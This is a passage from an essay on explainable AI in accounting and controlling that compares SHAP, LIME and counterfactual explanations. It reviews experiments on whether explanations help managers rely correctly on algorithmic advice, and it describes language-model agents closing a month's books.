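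The same is true of LIME and SHAP. In the quarter-end example, the model may forecast 70 because, in past years, the large customer was late at quarter-end mainly when trade was bad and other customers were holding back payment too. The forecast would be 120 if the customer paid on time, but telephoning the customer would not necessarily bring in an extra £50,000, because the call would not make the other customers pay.

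Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. Suppose the wholesaler sends a reminder every ten days, so the number of reminders and the number of days overdue carry the same information. One version of the model uses only the days, and another uses only the reminders. They give identical forecasts for every real invoice, and in one case both lower the forecast from 100 to 70. If the explanation software varies the two inputs independently, it attributes the whole −30 to days in the first version and to reminders in the second. If it accounts for the correlation, it attributes −15 to each input in both versions, even though each version ignores one of them. A manager who saw −30 next to "reminders" might decide to send fewer reminders.

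Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP accounts for connections between inputs, but their general-purpose approximations assume that the inputs are independent, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes. The software then tests the model on cases that cannot occur, such as an invoice 60 days overdue with no reminders, and the manager learns little from how the model behaves on them.

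### When the methods disagree

The three methods can give different explanations of the same forecast. The table below applies them to the forecast of 70. The LIME results assume a fit that gives full weight to the actual case, half weight to each case with one fact unknown, and a quarter weight to the case with both unknown. The counterfactuals use the four underlying forecasts above.

| Method | Late customer | Quarter-end |
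|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −30 | 0 |
| LIME, with these weights | −33 | −3 |
| Counterfactual, changing one fact | −50 | −15 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between the forecast and the average forecast among the inputs, LIME fits a simple approximation of the model near the actual case, and the counterfactuals start from the actual case and change one fact. A manager who wants to know what the forecast would be in an ordinary month with the customer still late needs the −15, but a typical screen would not show her that the zero measures something else.

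A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME generates its variations at random, so its explanations are partly uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this. The manager could check by running LIME twice on the same invoice.

### The defenders' replies

Rudin objected that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only a complete description of the model can be completely faithful to it. They ask for faithfulness near the case being explained, and recommend measuring it and showing the result to the user. In the quarter-end example, the LIME formula misses the four averages by 2 to 9. If the screen displayed those errors next to an effect of −3, the manager would know not to rely on it much. Ribeiro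 and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful simple formula if the model is very irregular even near the case.

Lundberg and Lee treat disagreement between methods as a reason to choose theirs. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and with the usual choices its credits may not add up to the forecast. In the table, they bring the total to about 72 instead of 70. With a different set of weights, the same fitting procedure gives the Shapley values. This is a good argument for SHAP over an arbitrary version of LIME, but it doesn't settle how to handle correlated inputs, because the uniqueness proof assumes a rule for handling unknown facts.

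A later version for tree models, Tree SHAP, also measures interactions, which corrects the misleading zero. In the example, the late customer alone accounts for −20 and quarter-end alone for +10, which would bring the forecast to 90. The remaining −20 comes from the combination of the two. Ordinary SHAP splits that −20 equally between the two facts, so quarter-end gets 10 − 10 = 0. A screen that showed the three numbers separately would be much harder to misread. The difficulty is that the number of pairs rises from one with two facts to 325 with 26.

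Somebody who wants to check a model needs an explanation that describes the model, which is a reply to the complaint that explanations describe nothing else. The word "Posting" was a bad reason for a prediction, but the explanation reported it faithfully, so people could see it and reject the model. This works when the model relies on something a person can recognise as foolish. It would not have exposed the wholesaler's missing contract terms, because relying on an excellent payment history does not look foolish.

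### ACCA's case for starting with the user

ACCA published *Explainable AI* in February 2020 for accountants who have to judge AI systems but don't build them. ACCA wanted suppliers to design products with explanations that users can read, rather than leave explainability to tools that developers add later. How much explanation to provide depends on what is at stake and who is asking. A bank's managers may want to know how a lending model behaves overall, while an applicant who was refused a mortgage wants to know only about her own case.

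ACCA illustrates the benefit with a model that flags suspicious transactions. Trained on the records of full-time office staff, the model learns that entries outside office hours are often suspicious. When the company applies it to everyone, it flags large numbers of legitimate entries by shift workers, and people have to investigate each one. If every alert listed its main reasons, the time of posting would keep appearing. An accountant would need both this explanation and knowledge of the night shift to suggest a better input, such as whether a person had posted the entry outside their own contracted hours.

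The report's November 2019 survey of accountants is often useful, but its headline figure should be read carefully. According to the summary, 54% agreed that explainability, or the lack of it, affects accountants' ability to display scepticism, which means questioning evidence rather than accepting it as presented. The report's chart shows 56% agreeing and 24% disagreeing, but it covers only the 269 of 1,063 respondents who already knew of explainable AI. About 150 people therefore agreed, or 14% of everyone surveyed, and they were the ones most likely to have read that explainability matters. The survey recorded opinions about scepticism and did not test whether anyone became more sceptical.

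Most of ACCA's practical examples come from firms that sell the systems, though some are instructive. MindBridge, which makes audit software, describes a sales invoice that looked normal at first, but the software flagged it for unusual account codes. Reviewers compared it with similar transactions and found that it included sales tax by mistake. Prudent.ai, another audit supplier, uses SHAP to list the reasons for each alert. Fluidly, which sold cash-flow forecasts to small businesses, drew users' attention to how uncertain its forecasts were, which LIME and SHAP do not measure.

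ACCA also warned that it would be a "supreme irony" if people who worried about a black box then accepted LIME's explanations of it without question.

### Goodwill payments at BMW

*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to design explanations around users in a working business process. In the car trade, a goodwill payment is a manufacturer's contribution to a repair after the warranty has run out. The manufacturer has no legal duty to pay but wants to keep its customers. Dealers submit the requests, and at BMW an assessor decides what percentage of the cost to cover. Written rules could deal with only about half of 688,879 earlier requests, which left 339,391 for people to assess.

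BMW had a gradient-boosted model that recommended what percentage of a repair's cost the company should pay, in steps of ten, from 26 inputs such as the car's age, its mileage and the expected cost of the repair. The model learned to reproduce past assessors' decisions. Nobody can find out afterwards whether paying 60% would have served the company better than the 40% it paid, so a manager could not follow Ackoff's advice to judge a model by comparing its forecasts with results. Haas and colleagues propose that the assessor first reach her own decision and then, if the model's recommendation differs, read the explanation and decide whether to change her mind.

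Haas and colleagues grouped the people involved by what they needed. Assessors use the recommendations in individual cases. IT specialists build and maintain the model. Business specialists, internal auditors and managers check that it follows the company's policy. In a first survey, 36 people from these groups rated several kinds of explanation, including lists of the most important inputs, rules, similar past cases and counterfactuals. Every group found all of them useful, but lists of important inputs for a single case received the highest ratings, especially from the IT specialists and the people who check the model.

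Haas and colleagues had expected respondents to prefer rules, because the company already used a rule system. When respondents did not, the researchers suspected that people were tired of that system after ten years of additions. They had also expected managers to want an overall picture of the model, but managers preferred individual cases too. The researchers acknowledge that many respondents may not have understood how the kinds of explanation differed.

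They chose Kernel SHAP, an approximation that works with any model. An exact calculation with 26 inputs would need about 67 million combinations for every request. The software sampled 3,000 of them and took up to 25 seconds, which was acceptable because assessors did not look at a request immediately.

The faithfulness test used 578 requests. It replaced the input that SHAP ranked highest with random values from other requests, measured how much the model's error grew, then replaced the next input, and so on. If the ranking reflects what the model really uses, the error should jump at the start and grow more slowly later. It did for both labour and parts, which is reasonable evidence that the top of the ranking was right. But replacing inputs at random ignores the connections between them, just as Kernel SHAP does, so the test could not reveal errors caused by ignoring those connections.

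They also checked whether explanations stayed the same when a case barely changed, for example when the car was a month older or the parts cost 10 more. In 100 test cases, the recommendation almost never changed.

| Share of test cases that changed | Labour costs | Parts costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1% | 0% |
| Two most important inputs | 4% | 0% |
| Three most important inputs | 12% | 18% |
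| Five most important inputs | 47% | 53% |

Haas and colleagues considered this stable enough because the top two inputs were so steady. An assessor who passes five reasons on to a dealer should be more cautious, since a nearly identical car could easily have been given a different list.

In a second survey, 23 people chose between two written and two graphical versions of the SHAP results. The favourite was a text that set the reasons for a higher payment against the reasons for a lower one and compared the recommendation with what the dealer had asked for. The confidence interval for its share of the choices was 31% to 69%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The text ranked the inputs but did not say how much each one contributed, so users preferred the version with less information. This makes sense for assessors, who have to explain the decision to somebody else in words.

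The respondents agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would lead them to follow the recommendation, and could help them work faster. As with the auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment, these answers measure acceptance. Nobody tested whether assessors could identify a recommendation they should reject. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust may lead to over-reliance, and suggest monitoring whether assessors start to always or never agree with the system. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors, although the paper states that the company had no part in the study's design.

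### Explaining forecasts to controllers since then

The BMW model judged each request separately, but a controller's sales forecast usually depends on a sequence of past months. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García and Hidalgo, 2025) reviews why this makes standard explanations unreliable. Each month's sales resemble those of the month before and the same month a year earlier, so the inputs are almost always correlated. If a model uses the last 24 months as 24 separate inputs, SHAP may give March −4 and April +3 for no reason that a controller would recognise. Vector SHAP and WindowSHAP treat a run of months as one input, which produces fewer and steadier numbers.

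Other researchers have changed the forecasting model itself. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that produces SHAP values without random sampling. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Explainable AI for Energy Systems* (2026), the design builds explanation into training and keeps the forecasts accurate. The network forecasts energy use from inputs such as temperature and public holidays, but a company's sales may be less regular than energy use.

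An explanation can be faithful even when the forecast is little better than a guess. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) therefore combines SHAP values with a measure of how predictable each series is, so that an explanation does not give users confidence in a forecast of a series that is hard to predict. The combination covers both the reason for an output and the system's usual behaviour, two of the levels of understanding set out at the start.

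Researchers have also begun to put the numbers into words. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) instructs a language model to explain why the forecasting model produced its forecast and how much confidence the forecast deserves, in at most six bullet points and 200 words, for a reader with no background in statistics. SHAP values can help with the first question, but the second requires a record of past errors. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests written explanations by whether a stand-in for a human reader can use them to predict the model's forecast. The quarter-end explanation would do badly on such a test, because a reader who knew only the −30 and the 0 would predict 100 for a quarter-end with the customer paying on time, while the model predicts 120.

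Work with controllers themselves is at an earlier stage. KIT's *Explainable AI in Controlling* describes a pilot at MLP, a German financial services company. It reports that automatically generated explanations helped users understand and assess forecasts without reducing their accuracy, but gives no figures. *What's Past is Prologue* (Frost, Förster and Klier, 2025) presents a new method for explaining AI forecasts of this kind. The University of Ulm has been running a project, also called *Explainable AI in Controlling*, since September 2023, which also examines how explanations affect behaviour and decisions.

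In 2016 and 2017, researchers were working out how to calculate an explanation at all. Later projects study what users need from explanations and how they respond to them. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, found 58 studies of what users need, and grouped the needs under format, completeness, accuracy and how recent the information is. Feddersen (2024) found that more transparent forecasting displays reduced harmful manual adjustments. The research centre HeiCAD at the University of Düsseldorf describes an experiment that will give practitioners sales forecasts from people and from AI, and test whether explanations make them more willing to use the AI forecasts.

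## 2020 to 2026: experiments on whether explanations help managers

BMW's survey could not show whether explanations led to better decisions. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments that give some participants an explanation and others none. A few of them also count how many decisions participants get right.

### The arithmetic of appropriate reliance

Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and she is right 70% of the time when she decides for herself. If she follows 60% of the advice and cannot tell good advice from bad, she gets 48 of those 60 decisions right and 28 of the other 40, for a total of 76. If an explanation leads her to follow 90% of the advice but doesn't help her tell good from bad, she gets 72 + 7 = 79 right. She would get 80 right by following all the advice without reading the explanation. An experiment that measured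 only how often she followed the advice would make the explanation look like a great success, though it led to only three more right decisions.

Suppose an explanation helps a manager tell good advice from bad, so that she follows 90% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the advice | 72, all right | 6, all wrong |
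| She decides for herself | 8, of which 5.6 right | 14, of which 9.8 right |

She makes 87.4 right decisions, although she follows only 78 pieces of advice instead of 90.

If *r* is the share of right advice that she follows and *w* the share of wrong advice, then:

right decisions = 70 + 24*r* − 14*w*

Following right advice raises her chance of being right from 0.7 to 1 in up to 80 cases, which gives the 24. Following wrong advice lowers it from 0.7 to 0 in up to 20 cases, which gives the 14. An explanation that raises both shares by ten percentage points therefore leads to one more correct decision per 100. If the AI is right only 50 times in 100, the formula becomes 70 + 15*r* − 35*w*, and the same explanation leads to two fewer.

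The example assumes that she does as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is optimistic, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. If she is right in only half of those cases and in 75% of the others, her average is still 70%, but the total falls from 87.4 to 85, which is still better than following the AI every time.

Experiments on explanations measure up to four outcomes: whether people understand the system, whether they trust it, whether they use its advice, and whether they decide correctly. Where the advice is a number, researchers usually measure use as the weight on advice:

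weight = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − advice)

If a manager expects to sell 1,000 units, sees an algorithm's forecast of 1,200 and settles on 1,050, the manager has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

Much of this research began with a worry that people use algorithms too little. In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than they did in a person. In many experiments, researchers assume that the algorithm is always the better forecaster, so any increase in its use counts as an improvement. These experiments cannot detect over-reliance, in which people accept advice they should have rejected.

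### An explanation that disappointed people

A team at the University of Cologne had built a tool that recommended which spare parts a large equipment manufacturer should keep in stock. The company showed its planners how the tool worked because it expected them to follow the recommendations more. The planners said they appreciated the explanation, but the researchers did not know whether it had changed what the planners did.

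Researchers surveyed 450 undergraduates in an operations management class. About 94% said they would want an algorithm's advice on a managerial task, and about 95% wanted to know how it worked. The students then chose parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm that ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and picked from the top of the list. The advice was the best possible in every round. Students who had read how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than those who had not.

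Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020), in *Keep It Mystic?*, found the same with a forecasting task. Explaining a simple algorithm improved people's understanding of it, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts. To test whether this depended on the algorithm being simple, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, ran an experiment with 509 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. For each of ten products, workers looked at ten periods of demand, forecast the next period, saw an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own.

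The researchers gave three groups the same forecast. They told the first group only that an algorithm had made it. They told the second that it was the average of the last ten periods and showed them the formula. They told the third that it came from a neural network trained on 100,000 similar demand histories and gave them all the calculations needed to reproduce it.

| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
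|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Error of final forecasts (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The people who understood the algorithm best made the worst forecasts, with an error 21% higher than that of people who knew nothing about it. Explaining the neural network increased the use of its advice by six percentage points, but the improvement in accuracy was small and could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had copied the advice would have had an error of 66.

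Haubitz and colleagues think people found the average disappointing. They asked participants to rate how well the algorithm's complexity suited the task, from 1 (much too simple) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much too complex). For every point below 4, participants gave the advice about 15 percentage points less weight. Ratings above 4 made no clear difference. An earlier survey by Logg and colleagues may explain what people had expected. In that survey, 42% of respondents thought of an algorithm as a set of equations and only 14% as a single formula or piece of logic.

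Participants may also have had a more respectable reason for the rejections. The researchers generated demand that varied randomly around a constant level, so an average was the best forecast. A participant who saw demand rise over the last few periods may have objected that an average ignores trends. That would be a good objection in many businesses, but it was never right in this experiment. The experiment could therefore show only the harm from understanding, not any benefit.

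Even so, the result is awkward for Rudin and Little, who both wanted models that people can read, because people who see that a model is simple may reject it for that reason alone. The increased use of the neural network is also a weak argument for explanations, since a company could increase the use of a good average by falsely telling its staff that it was a neural network.

### How much to disclose

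The amount of information seems to matter as well as the kind of algorithm. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, Pinzger (2025) ran two experiments in which participants predicted sales. They received one forecast from a product manager and another from a data scientist who had built a forecasting algorithm, and said how much they relied on each.

One experiment varied whether participants learned how the algorithm worked and used a short exercise to put them in an analytic or intuitive frame of mind. The effect of disclosure did not depend on the frame of mind. The other experiment gave people little, moderate or detailed information about the algorithm. They relied on it more as they learned more, but only up to a point. This fits an older concern in accounting research that people given too much information stop using it well.

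Reliance also depended on things that have little to do with the quality of the advice. Participants relied on the algorithm more when its forecast was lower than the product manager's and when the two forecasts were further apart. People who found the algorithm more credible relied on it more, although highly intuitive people seemed to give credibility little weight. Pinzger treats greater reliance as the goal but warns that decision-makers should always question an algorithm's limits.

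### Sales forecasts from people and from AI

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, at the University of Düsseldorf, doubted that managers are averse to algorithms at all. In the usual experiment, people make a forecast and then choose whether to replace it with the algorithm's. They may be reluctant to switch because they are attached to their own work, or because they know how they reached their own figure but not how the algorithm reached its. Senior managers seldom face this choice, because other people prepare their forecasts for them. The objection doesn't undermine the Cologne comparison, because all three groups in it had made their own forecasts first.

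Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, gave participants two finished forecasts. In their first experiment, 138 people with an average of 27 years' work experience played a division's head of finance and reported a sales growth forecast to top management. A management accountant predicted growth of 4.2%. The other forecast, 5.9%, came from either an AI or another management accountant, with a past record either as good as the first accountant's or clearly better.

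| Source of the 5.9% forecast | Average forecast reported | Share of the way from 4.2% to 5.9% |
|---|---|---|
| AI, equal record | 4.66% | 27% |
| Person, equal record | 4.70% | 29% |
| AI, better record | 4.71% | 30% |
| Person, better record | 4.88% | 40% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest aversion, but it gives no sign of a strong one. More strikingly, participants made little use of the better forecaster. Its past errors added up to 7.3 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for the other. Kotzian and colleagues say that a rational person would report its 5.9% forecast unchanged. That is a little strict, because a worse forecast can still add information. If the two forecasters' errors were independent, the best mixture would give the better one a weight of about 84% and produce a forecast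 of roughly 5.6%. Participants gave it far less weight than that, whether it was a person or an AI.

The researchers conclude that people notice when a human forecaster has a better record but not when an AI does. The evidence is weak. On a seven-point scale, a better record raised ratings of the forecaster's performance by 0.46 points for a person and 0.21 for an AI, and even the larger increase is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

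Their second experiment, with 204 other people, added an explanation of how the less familiar forecast was made. The explanation had the same wording for a person as for an AI, and it gave no facts about the coming quarter. It moved the reported forecast about 0.2 percentage points towards the explained one, out of a gap of 1.5, which was not statistically significant. The effect was nearly the same for the AI (0.23) as for the person (0.19), so opacity did not put the AI at a particular disadvantage. A larger experiment might find that the effect is real, and an effect of that size would matter in practice.

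Prinz (2024), in *Management Accounting in the Age of Digitalization*, tested a similar explanation on 320 American Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw two forecasts of a wheat field's yield, 7.5 and 6.5 tons per hectare, and gave their own estimate. They then read how the source of the 6.5 forecast had worked and could revise their estimate. The average estimate fell from 6.94 to 6.89 tons. This change is statistically significant, but it is only a twentieth of the difference between the two forecasts, and 67% of participants did not revise their estimate.

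A better record affected people's figures much more than the explanation did. When the source of the 6.5 had been more accurate in the past, people reported an average of 6.80, compared with 7.08 when the two records were equal. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the explanation, because people saw it only after committing to a figure. A better record also had almost the same effect for an AI as for a person, which is further reason to doubt that people overlook an AI's record.

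In another experiment in the same dissertation, 374 people made an investment decision with advice from a fund manager or an AI. Explanations did not affect whether they accepted the AI, but how the researchers had presented AI beforehand did. Other studies of investors have had mixed results on whether people object to algorithms. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, let young adults choose whether their earnings would depend on a human fund manager or an algorithm, and found that they cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, found a moderate preference for human managers across five experiments with 3,828 people. Those experiments concerned morally controversial companies, which people may think a machine is not competent to judge.

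### Explaining the benefits instead of the workings

People's beliefs about what an algorithm is suited to also mattered in an experiment that Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula describe in FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*. Participants played a manager choosing one of three machines to buy or one of three applicants to hire, using five comparable criteria such as annual cost and flexibility. They could ask an algorithm for advice for a small fee, charged so that nobody would ask just out of curiosity.

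Without an explanation, about 50% of participants asked for the algorithm's advice on the machine and only about 20% on the applicant. Explaining the algorithm's general benefits raised requests about the applicant almost to the level of those about the machine, where the explanation made no difference. A technical explanation also helped, but less. Nearly 80% of those who asked for advice took some account of it in their decision.

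The explanation of benefits listed five reasons why the company's management thought asking for advice was beneficial. This is closer to a recommendation from the boss than to an explanation, so it is hardly surprising that more people asked for it. A manager who reads the list learns nothing about what the algorithm does with an applicant's data or where it tends to go wrong, and gains none of the four levels of understanding.

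The article reports how many participants asked, but not how many then chose the best machine or applicant. It also omits the total number of participants and their occupations. AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy body that sponsored the research, offers the results as practical guidance for moving organisations "from algorithm aversion to algorithm appreciation". In hiring, a company may not discover a poor choice for years, so it needs evidence that the advice is good before pursuing that aim. A company with that evidence could show it to managers instead of the five reasons.

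### When the advice is wrong

The experiments so far either gave people the best possible advice or did not measure how often people were right to follow it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues centred their experiment on wrong advice in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a judgement, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. For 102 of them, the screen also showed which facts about the car had influenced the AI, calculated with SHAP. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their answers were right.

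The model had given the right answer for 98% of the cars in an ordinary test. The researchers altered some of its input data so that half of its recommendations were wrong. They then counted how often participants corrected a wrong answer by following good advice or abandoned a right answer by following bad advice. Out of twelve answers, participants corrected an average of 0.6 wrong ones and abandoned 1.0 right ones, so consulting the AI made them slightly less accurate.

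Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects on whether people accept wrong advice from an AI. Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and were more willing to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice. The first pattern was stronger, so overall, participants who found the AI more transparent accepted more wrong advice. They also accepted more right advice, to about the same degree.

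This is a plausible account of how over-reliance develops, but the experiment does not establish that explanations cause it. The researchers randomly assigned who saw an explanation but not who found the AI transparent, and someone who already trusts a system may well say afterwards that its reasoning was clear. The explanation had only a small effect on perceived transparency (0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship), and perceived transparency had only a small overall effect on accepting wrong advice (0.17). Multiplied together, these give 0.03, which is close to zero.

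Comparing people who saw explanations directly with people who did not is more informative. The correlations that Matschak and colleagues report imply that those who saw explanations abandoned, on average, about 0.3 more right answers in twelve and corrected about 0.1 more wrong ones. A difference of 0.3 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The safest reading is that the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong, and may have done some harm.

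An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is also no better than a coin toss. In the example with 100 decisions, an explanation that made people follow all advice a little more did harm when the AI was right 50 times and helped slightly when it was right 80 times. The same holds here, so the experiment shows a risk with inaccurate systems. It does not show that SHAP would make decisions worse at a company with an accurate model, though a manager may not know whether her model is accurate.

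### Advice that users cannot check

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, published by the German research institute ZEW, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 online participants an estimation task with help from an algorithm and found that participants could not verify how good the algorithm was. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

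The researchers explained to some participants how the algorithm worked. This helped them recognise that the algorithm was biased, but their decisions became markedly worse. Understanding and performance had also moved in opposite directions when the Cologne team explained an average.

The reason may be that noticing a bias is easier than correcting for it. Suppose a cash forecast is always about £100,000 too high, and the manager's own guesses miss by £300,000. She can correct the forecast by subtracting £100,000 if she knows the size of the bias, but if she knows only that the forecast is biased, she may use her own guess instead, which triples the error. She can learn from an explanation of the algorithm that there is a bias and even where it comes from, but she would normally need past results to know how large it is.

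Biermann and colleagues also found that telling participants the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. Ackoff had recommended much the same remedy in 1967.

### From online workers to managers

Few of the people in these experiments were managers, and hardly any were controllers. Haubitz and colleagues, Matschak and colleagues, Biermann and colleagues and Prinz (in the wheat experiment) all recruited online, and the Cologne pilot used students. Of the 320 participants in the wheat experiment, 85 said they worked in management and 15 said they worked as accountants or auditors. Kotzian and colleagues' participants were the most similar to managers and controllers because they had long experience of business, but only 19% in the first experiment and 4% in the second worked in management accounting.

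Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Prinz found no differences between occupations in how people responded to the explanation, but the groups were small, and forecasting a wheat field is equally unfamiliar to a lawyer and a finance director. Unlike online workers, managers know their business, including details such as the wholesaler's new payment terms. Participants who know only what is on the screen have little with which to catch a wrong answer. Haubitz and colleagues propose studying the effect of business knowledge next, because a person with information the algorithm lacks should sometimes overrule it.

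Results from outside business are also mixed. In the earlier studies that Haubitz and colleagues review, people liked music recommendations more when they could see where they came from, and trusted an online shop's recommendation system more when it gave explanations. Explaining an art recommendation made people more likely to accept it but didn't increase their trust in the system. Kizilcec found that telling people too much about how an algorithm had graded work could reduce their trust, which resembles Pinzger's threshold. People who saw how an algorithm had guessed their mood from a short text thought it less accurate, much as people in the Cologne experiments thought less of an average. Most of these studies measured trust or liking, and the tasks involved taste or feeling, so they provide little evidence on whether explanations help people make correct decisions.

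### Designs that helped

Telling people the right answer after each decision is the only one of these designs that has been shown to improve decisions. It suits the wholesaler's cash forecast but not BMW's goodwill payments, which have no known right answer. A controller who estimates the cost of a future car can practise on cars already in production, whose costs the company knows.

A record of past accuracy is the nearest substitute. In the wheat experiment, it clearly shifted people towards the better source, which should improve decisions as long as past accuracy is a reliable guide to future accuracy. But the experiment with growth forecasts suggests that people may hardly react to a table and a chart of past errors, so a company probably has to do more than display them. Kotzian and colleagues say that a company cannot assume its staff will notice how well an algorithm performs. An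 earlier version of the work, in Prinz's dissertation, suggests urging users to examine the records in detail.

People are more willing to use an algorithm's forecast if they can change it. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* describes a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which significantly more people chose an algorithm over their own forecasts if they could adjust its answer by a few percentage points. A tight limit on adjustments reduces the harm a manager can do to a good forecast, but it can also stop her from correcting a bad one. If the wholesaler's system allowed changes of up to 5%, the manager could take only £120,000 off the October forecast of £2.4 million, even though she knew that £285,000 of it would not arrive.

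Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards that they did not test. The system would warn users that an explanation is an approximation, remind them that the final decision is theirs, and make them record their own judgement before they see the explanation. Participants in their experiment gave a first answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and still abandoned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. BMW's planned procedure, in which the assessor decides before reading the explanation, therefore needs another safeguard against wrong advice. Requiring her to write down why she is changing her mind, which is close to another suggestion by Matschak and colleagues, would at least give the company a record to check.

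## 2023 to 2026: language models and the question of pace

The people in those experiments received one forecast or recommendation at a time. Since 2023, companies have also begun to give accounting work to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A model run as an AI agent can open files, do sums and post entries, so a manager may receive a finished set of monthly accounts instead of a single figure to accept or reject.

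### How an agent closes a month's books

Closing the books means getting a month's records complete and correct enough to report from. An accountant compares the ledger with the bank statement, adds costs whose bills have not arrived, corrects mistakes and explains the results.

An agent works in a loop. The company gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as one for opening spreadsheets and one for posting journal entries. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents 91 tools and up to 500 steps per task.

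The instructions given to an AI accounting system can be short. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) describes giving Anthropic's model Claude a small firm's raw 2025 data from one bank account and one payments account. He told it that the firm used accrual accounting, which records costs and income when they arise rather than when money moves, and offered to answer questions. Larger companies may divide the work among several agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for accruals, fixed assets, journal entries and invoice matching between companies in the same group.

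Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent for its October close. The haulier's October bill has not arrived, so the agent has to estimate it.

| Step | What the agent does | What the finance manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Opens the ledger, bank statement, bills and contracts | Which files it opened and which it left out |
| Match | Pairs each bank receipt with an invoice | Whether the names and amounts agree |
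| Estimate | Puts October's freight at £18,000 | The earlier bills and the sum, if it used a spreadsheet |
| Post | Adds £18,000 to freight costs and to money owed | Whether the accounts and the month are right |
| Report | Writes that freight rose because of extra deliveries | How many deliveries there were |

She can follow much more here than she could with the 500 trees, because the agent works with the same documents as an accountant and the software can log every request. But she cannot tell from the log why the model chose each step, such as why it opened the haulage contract but not the email about new rates, or why it settled on £18,000. The wholesaler's forecasting model used up to 32,000 values, while Qwen3.5-397B, the weakest of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested, has about 397 billion.

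A full log makes the agent's work transparent, but it can also be too long to make that work explainable. A manager who spent one minute on each of 500 steps would need more than eight hours to read it, which could be longer than she would take to do the task herself.

### Accountants who already use AI

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants using a simpler system. Their partner company's software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies, and the accountant can change what it suggests. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. Their accountants moved about 8.5% of their time,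 or nearly three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality.

The software attached a confidence score to each suggestion. Senior accountants stepped in when the score fell, but Stanford GSB reports that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions as given, even when the software flagged them as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie's further finding that some less experienced accountants used the AI too little. Junior staff's over-reliance fits Arnold and Sutton's theory.

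A confidence score is useful because it describes how the system behaves, which is one of the levels of understanding set out at the start. It needs testing like any other claim about behaviour. If 100 suggestions each have a score of 70%, about 70 of them should be right, and a firm can check this by counting how many were.

The firms in the study chose whether to use AI. Well-run firms may adopt new software early and also close their books quickly, in which case the AI accounts for less than the full 7.5 days. The survey has a similar weakness, since nearly all its respondents used the partner company's software, as the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out. Choi and Xie registered an experiment with about 300 accountants partly to address this selection problem. A faster close and a more detailed ledger also don't guarantee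 correct entries. For example, a firm can split "travel" into flights, hotels and taxis and still record half the taxi fares in the wrong month.

### Tests in which agents do the whole job

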